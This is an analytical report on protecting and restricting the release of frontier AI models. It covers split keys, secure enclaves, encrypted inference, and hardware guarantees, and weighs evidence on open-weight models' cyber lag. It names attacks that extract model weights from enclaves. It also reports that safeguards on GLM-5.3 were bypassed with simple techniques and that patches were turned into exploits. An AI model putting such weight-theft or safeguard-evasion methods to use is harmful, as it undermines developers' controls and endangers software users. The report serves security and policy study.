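A developer can bind itself by giving up sole control of the key. Secret sharing divides a key into shares so that a set number of holders must cooperate to recover it. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17.

Let the secret be 9. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 5, which gives the line f(x) = 9 + 5x. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Three parties each receive one point:

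- The developer gets f(1) = 14.
- A government agency gets f(2) = 19, which becomes 2.
- An independent auditor gets f(3) = 24, which becomes 7.

Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Between the developer's point and the agency's, the value changes by 2 − 14 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. One step back from the developer's point gives the secret, 14 − 5 = 9. The agency's and auditor's points also give a slope of 7 − 2 = 5, and two steps back from the agency's point gives 2 − 10 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17. The developer's and auditor's points are two steps apart and differ by 7 − 14 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17, so each step is 5 and the secret is again 9.

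One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The developer knows that the line equals 14 at x = 1, but exactly one such line exists for every possible secret from 0 to 16. A secret of 0 would need a slope of 14, and a secret of 3 a slope of 11. Because the slope was random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Anyone could try 17 possibilities, so real schemes choose the secret from a range far too large to search.

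Companies already ask for second approvals without using split keys. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that nobody have standing access to critical systems. An engineer would have to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. If software only records the coworker's approval and then grants access, an administrator who controls the software can skip that step. With a split key, the second person supplies a number that the first does not have, so an administrator cannot bypass the second person by changing a setting. The joint review that Anthropic and the US government carry out for the top access tier would become technical enforcement in the strong sense if the model could not start without the government's share of the key.

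The key holders would still have to judge which loader to approve and where it may run, and they could be deceived or pressured like any other reviewer. If two of the three shares are enough to unlock the model, two holders can overrule the third. Requiring all three prevents this, but then any holder can stop the model from starting, and one lost share locks everybody out. The holders can also approve only a version of the loader, not each of millions of requests. Separate keys for removable modules would at least let them approve one capability at a time.

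It also matters where the holders combine their shares. If the developer assembles the key on its own computer, it can keep a copy and no longer need the other holders' approval. An attested enclave could instead assemble the key, use it and erase it. This still fails if the developer has another copy of the weights, which is difficult to rule out because it trained the model. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside an enclave, or destroying the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers, but describes the project as early research.

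### Speed and current use

Enclaves used to be a poor fit for the largest models. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that Nvidia's confidential mode did not yet support work spread across several chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do support this, and recent measurements suggest that slowness is no longer a good reason to avoid enclaves.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that confidential mode reduced throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches and inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 chips by running each workload on the same machine with confidential mode on and off.

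| Workload on B200 chips | Speed lost to confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Poorly configured or unsuitable workloads | 30–40% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Confidential mode does not slow the chips' calculations, and almost all the extra time goes to encrypted communication. Each instruction to a chip took about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial test that sent 181 separate instructions for each generated token, the work took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when the researchers bundled the instructions. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but the paired runs make the comparison fairly convincing. The researchers assumed, without testing, that the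 enclaves were secure.

Most products and projects so far aim to protect customers' text. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service meant to hide prompts and answers even from the company that runs the underlying computers. Protecting a model from the hardware's owner is a different goal, although the same enclave can serve both. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* reports work with the company Tinfoil on running a proprietary model on outside infrastructure. Part of the difficulty is loading such large weight files securely.

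### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Enclaves are much weaker against someone who can open the computer. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke Intel and AMD server enclaves by observing the traffic between processor and memory. The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing this traffic at around $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

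On a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, the researchers extracted a secret key that attestation depends on, which let them produce a valid attestation for software running outside any enclave. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI work without protection. A key service that relied on these attestations would send the decryption key to the attacker, and a single such release is enough for the weights to be lost.

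Intel (2025) responded to the research by saying it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors. Server enclaves rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. Because the attack requires physical access, it does not help a hacker in another country who has only broken into the network, but it could help a technician inside the building who also gained control of the operating system.

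This is a serious limitation for a release like LLaMA's. If Meta had sent each approved researcher a server with the weights locked in an enclave, casual copying would have been much harder. But a determined recipient would have had the machine, full control of its software and as much time as needed.

As a defence, the key service can accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. This should work reasonably well for a developer and a large cloud company, but it means trusting the people who guard the building. Some attacks also do not need physical access. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes CacheWarp, a software attack from 2023 that defeated one of AMD's protections, and HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by analysing encrypted data.

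### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip with secrets, because the chip would never decrypt anything. A server can add the encrypted forms of 3 and 4 without learning either number and get an encrypted 7 that only the holder of the key can read. A language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a server can in principle run one this way by approximating the remaining operations.

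If the developer encrypted the weights like this, a thief could copy and even run them, but the answers would come out encrypted. Most current research protects only the user's prompt. In Themis, a system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built to process encrypted prompts, the server holds the weights in readable form, and the threat model explicitly leaves them unprotected. Encrypting the weights as well would require multiplying encrypted numbers together throughout the model, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) singles out as especially computationally demanding.

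Even protecting only the prompt is very slow. On one H100, Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, roughly 100 words, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. An adaptation of an earlier method took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

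Progress has been fast, but it began from a very slow start. Without encryption, the same step takes about 2 trillion arithmetic operations, which an H100 can do in around a hundredth of a second. The best single-chip result is roughly 10,000 times slower, and that time covers only processing the prompt, not generating a long answer. *Cachemir* (2026), which addresses text generation, also tested nothing larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters.

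Some systems save time by letting the user's computer decrypt intermediate results and do the hardest operations itself. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) used this approach and still needed 1.86 hours per example. This kind of encryption protects users' data but can make the model easier to steal, because the user sees the numbers passing between short sections of the model and can work out each section's weights by ordinary regression.

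### Guarantees built into the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, also rely on trusted hardware but aim to withstand attackers who have physical possession of the machine, including states. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor", which handles all data going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

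For weights, the device's main use would be controlled deployment. It would encrypt a model before the model left, so that only particular other devices could decrypt it, and only with the required safeguards running. That would make it possible to give other states locked copies. The device could also restrict where a chip operates, cap the computing power used for training, or stop certain work when a licence expires.

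The guarantee processor might also block the chip unless it installed an update about every three months. Regular updates would fix security flaws, but they would give whoever signs them great power over every chip, which is one reason for the proposals to require several states to approve each change.

FlexHEGs remain a proposal, though parts of the technology exist in today's enclaves. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out requirements such as a reliable clock, without which a time-limited licence would be easy to evade. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough, partly because chip makers rush new products to market.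 Older chips are also a problem, and in *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) leave open whether external monitoring could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

Attackers could also compromise devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That is useful against a state trying to evade a limit on training, because it would need many chips. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised device may be enough to extract a model, and this test would catch a single device only 0.1% of the time. Their other proposed checks include continuous oversight of factories and random allocation of devices to customers, so that an attacker could not count on receiving the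 compromised one.

### Misuse that leaves the weights in place

Even if the enclave, the split key and the hardware all work perfectly, an approved user who wants to attack a hospital can still send requests to the hosted model, and the enclave will process them like any others. If the enclave also hides the text from the provider, monitoring becomes harder. Requiring a classifier's signature on every request would ensure that each one is checked, but it would not make the classifier more accurate.

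Users could also still distill the model, which means training another model on its answers. Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because the answers are what the provider is selling. At 4 bytes per token, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the terabyte of weights in the earlier example. That traffic could look like ordinary use if it were spread over many accounts. The new model would probably be weaker than the original, but the user would have its weights, and the original developer could not disable it by withholding a decryption key.

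## Whether restricted release buys useful time

Outsiders can obtain a restricted capability through distillation. A rival can also train its own model to the same level and publish the weights, and then the first developer's reviewers, classifiers and encryption keys no longer keep the capability from outsiders. Restriction can therefore only delay the spread of a capability. The value of restriction depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do in that time.

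### The objection from diffusion and exclusion

Critics of restricted release argue that the delay is too short to justify its drawbacks. Attackers can soon use an open-weight model without permission, while defenders spend the intervening months applying for access, waiting for reviewers and working around classifiers. Most defenders who get early access are large companies, which gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Organisations in other countries depend on decisions made in the United States. Stronger technical enforcement does not answer this objection, because even perfect security for Anthropic's weights would not stop attackers from using a Chinese model with the same abilities.

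Uren (2026) made the argument from diffusion in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He was responding to a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He took the warning to mean that governments no longer thought they could confine offensive hacking capabilities to benign users, and he agreed.

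Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, is more concerned about defenders. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026), he warned that treating a restricted model as indispensable could discourage organisations from adopting tools they can already get, and could concentrate a critical defensive capability in one company. A few days later he added, "You don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws." AISLE runs its own system for finding flaws, so Fort has a commercial interest in this view.

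The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, made a similar argument against restricted release when it launched its GLM-5.3 model in August. According to a wire report by Baptista and Chen, it said that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. But Z.ai also briefly restricted its own release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

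Supporters of restriction can accept that capabilities spread, because even a temporary restriction can have a lasting benefit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If defenders repair a flaw before attackers have a model that can find it, the repair still works after open models catch up.

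Some of that benefit also reaches people outside the programme. A small business gains when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software it uses. Where everyone runs the same code, this is a fairly good answer to the complaint about exclusion. Such repairs do not help a water company in a country without access if the flaw is in software that only the water company uses.

### The precedent of GPT-2

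OpenAI tried to gain time in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, an approach Shevlane classed as selective disclosure. In February it published a version less than a tenth the size of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and phishing messages. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

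OpenAI and outside researchers used the nine months to study the risks, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the results. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but did not consider the detector accurate enough to use alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the published versions.

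OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, but its head start lasted about six. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

The absence of misuse is hard to interpret. Staged release may have given platforms time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been useful enough to attract criminals. Text from the two largest versions differed little in credibility, which suggests that holding back the largest prevented little harm. OpenAI did learn something about the risks before it released the full model, but GPT-2 posed no known danger that defenders could fix in the meantime. Software flaws are a better test of whether a head start helps, because defenders can fix them.

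### Whether small models already had the capability

If open-weight models could already do what Claude Mythos Preview did, restricting its release gave defenders no head start. Fort tested this within days of the Glasswing announcement. He took flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do, extracted the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, and another labelled the code robust.

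Each model received the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with notes about where the function's input came from, whereas Mythos had searched the code for itself. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already pointed out is much easier than finding it unaided. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same criticism.

A model that searches a whole system also has to recognise safe code. Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and five wrongly reported a flaw at least once. If a scanner made that mistake on 10% of the roughly 35,000 files in the core of FreeBSD, it would produce about 3,500 false reports. Fort acknowledged that his test did not show open models could find and exploit the flaw unaided.

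His follow-up, *System Over Model* (Fort, 2026), came closer. AISLE built a simple scanner that gave a model the entire 1,653-line file and then had it check its own findings. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B found the flaw in all three runs and correctly cleared the repaired version in all three. Of two smaller open-weight models, one found the flaw in two runs and the other in one.

AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD core with GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, and the team reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants. Some were real, unfixed bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. The company's experiments that weekend, including this scan, cost under $100 in total API fees.

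This discovery was made without a pointer to the right function, although AISLE had written the prompts to look for particular kinds of memory error, and people and stronger tools did the final sorting. An independent researcher who writes as clearbluejar got less clear results in *System Over Model, Tested*. The researcher ran two open-weight models on about 50 files and at first thought both had missed the flaw, but a second run put that in doubt.

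Mythos had a clearer advantage in building attacks. The full FreeBSD exploit was too large for the space the flaw provided, so Mythos split it across 15 requests. None of Fort's models produced this solution. Several produced alternatives, but he did not test whether they worked.

Fort's results support restriction in one respect, although they are usually taken as an argument against it. If cheap models can already find many flaws, defenders outside Glasswing lost less from restriction than the publicity suggested, and less than attackers, who also need working exploits.

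### How long the lead lasts

AISI measures the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July, it found that on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks with many steps, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

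*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) used an index that the research group Epoch AI built from cybersecurity tests. On that index, the newer GLM-5.3 was at the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

General benchmarks give a shorter lag. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights came out on 4 November, had the same score as a closed model released 64 days earlier. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days. The measured lag therefore depends partly on how recently an open-weight model came out. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

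The choice of test affects the measured lag at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on tests with private questions but only four to six on tests with public ones. Developers may be training on the public questions or on very similar material.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models are closer to the best closed models at finding flaws than at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, but did less well on other security tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). When US and UK government institutes tested the open-weight Kimi K3 in July, it could not run code of its choosing on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models averaged 20 successes with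 their safeguards off, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

The dates also allow a rough estimate of the lead Glasswing gave its members. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. If Z.ai kept to its two-week delay, it released the weights in late August, less than five months after Glasswing began.

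A stricter comparison gives a longer lead. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on the institute's new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out almost seven months after Glasswing began. The original members therefore had a lead of between five and seven months.

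Other defenders had much less time. The organisations Anthropic announced on 2 June had under three months before GLM-5.3's weights were due. A security firm that had to wait for the public application route in October had no lead over GLM-5.3. These firms could use weaker public models in the meantime, but admitting defenders slowly shortens the lead they get from restricted release.

### What defenders did with the lead

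By 22 May Anthropic reported that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Firefox is the clearest example because its developer, Mozilla, published its own account. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's statement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's team may have put more work into the later search, so the twelvefold increase may not be due to the model alone. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said an elite human researcher could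 have found any of the bugs it had seen. The model's advantage was speed, and Mozilla had enough engineers to keep up with it.

Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and by May had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and found that 1,587, or 90.6%, were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not write repairs fast enough.

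Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, checked progress again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when the project was nearly five months old. Anthropic's total had risen to 26,153 findings. Of these, 2,736 (10.5%) appeared in its public disclosure ledger, which listed 202 (0.8% of all findings) as fixed. The often repeated claim that defenders had fixed under 1% of what Glasswing found comes from these numbers.

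That claim is misleading. The 26,153 appear to come from Anthropic's open-source scan, not from the partners' own software. Anthropic's May update gives no total of repairs for the partners' software. The 26,153 also include thousands of unchecked findings, some of which will turn out to be false. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, or 1.6%, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts. A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed. That share was about 9%, since the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 2,096 as still waiting with maintainers.

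Even on this measure, repair was slow. Garrity also found signs that checking takes a large share of the effort. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the number fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. In 18 cases, someone had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

Companies that scan their own code seem to do much better at repairing flaws than open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The result also supports Fort's argument, since none of these customers needed the restricted model.

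Open-weight models can also help defenders. SC Media cites Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. This is another developer's count of its own model's findings, and it does not show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

### How many flaws a head start could remove

A simple calculation shows how the length of the lead and the speed of repair work together. Suppose that defenders fix a constant share *r* of the remaining flaws each month. After *n* months, the share they have fixed is

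1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 90% remain after one month, 81% after two and about 73% after three, so defenders have fixed about 27% in three months. The rates in the table are invented, but the three-month and six-month periods roughly match the lags on general benchmarks and on cybersecurity, respectively.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Fixed after three months | Fixed after six months |
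|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 30% | 66% | 88% |

If maintainers fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, doubling the lead from three months to six raises the share fixed by 20 percentage points. Tripling the repair rate instead raises it by 39 points. If maintainers can fix only 1% a month, another three months makes little difference. A developer that restricts a model therefore has good reason to spend money on checking and repairing flaws as well as on access controls.

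The calculation overestimates how much defenders gain from the lead. It assumes that attackers find nothing during that time, although they already have older models and their own skills. It also assumes that defenders fix a constant share of flaws each month, whereas an overloaded team may fix a constant number. A team that can repair 20 flaws a month would fix 6% of 1,000 flaws in three months and 12% in six, however quickly the model found them. The calculation also leaves out the flaws that programmers introduce as they add code.

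A patch also protects users only once they install it. In open-source projects, anyone can read a patch as soon as the developers publish it, which may be weeks before the updated program reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such patches into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks required the victim only to click a link. Rushing to patch software before the lead ends can therefore give attackers more patches to turn into attacks, unless updates reach users quickly.

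The calculation also treats all flaws as equally important. Defenders who start with the worst ones could remove most of the danger by fixing a small share. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and fixing 88% of 1,000 would still leave about 120.

### Whether the delay prevented attacks

The spread of capable open-weight models partly tests how much harm the restriction prevented. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more attacks after a leak, but not a disaster. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had also seen no increase by mid-September in attackers' use of previously unknown flaws. He thought old, unrepaired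 flaws still served most criminals well enough.

Researchers then disclosed a series of critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, during what some called "Black October". By the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of forced repairs. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in a successful attack.

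None of this shows how much the restriction helped. September may have been quiet because Mythos was less dangerous than Anthropic feared, because attackers needed more time to learn to use GLM-5.3, or because Glasswing's members had already fixed the flaws that would have done the most damage. The public record would look roughly the same in each case. Developers have published few figures on how often people misuse their models, so outsiders cannot compare misuse of restricted and unrestricted ones.

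Most of the evidence that defenders benefited comes from Anthropic and its partners, and it counts flaws found rather than attacks prevented. Nobody has published a comparison with similar organisations that lacked access. Because Anthropic admitted organisations in stages, researchers could compare attacks on the April members' software with attacks on the software of those that joined in June. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose members for their importance rather than at random. It would also require both groups to disclose when attackers had exploited their software, which companies are often reluctant to do.
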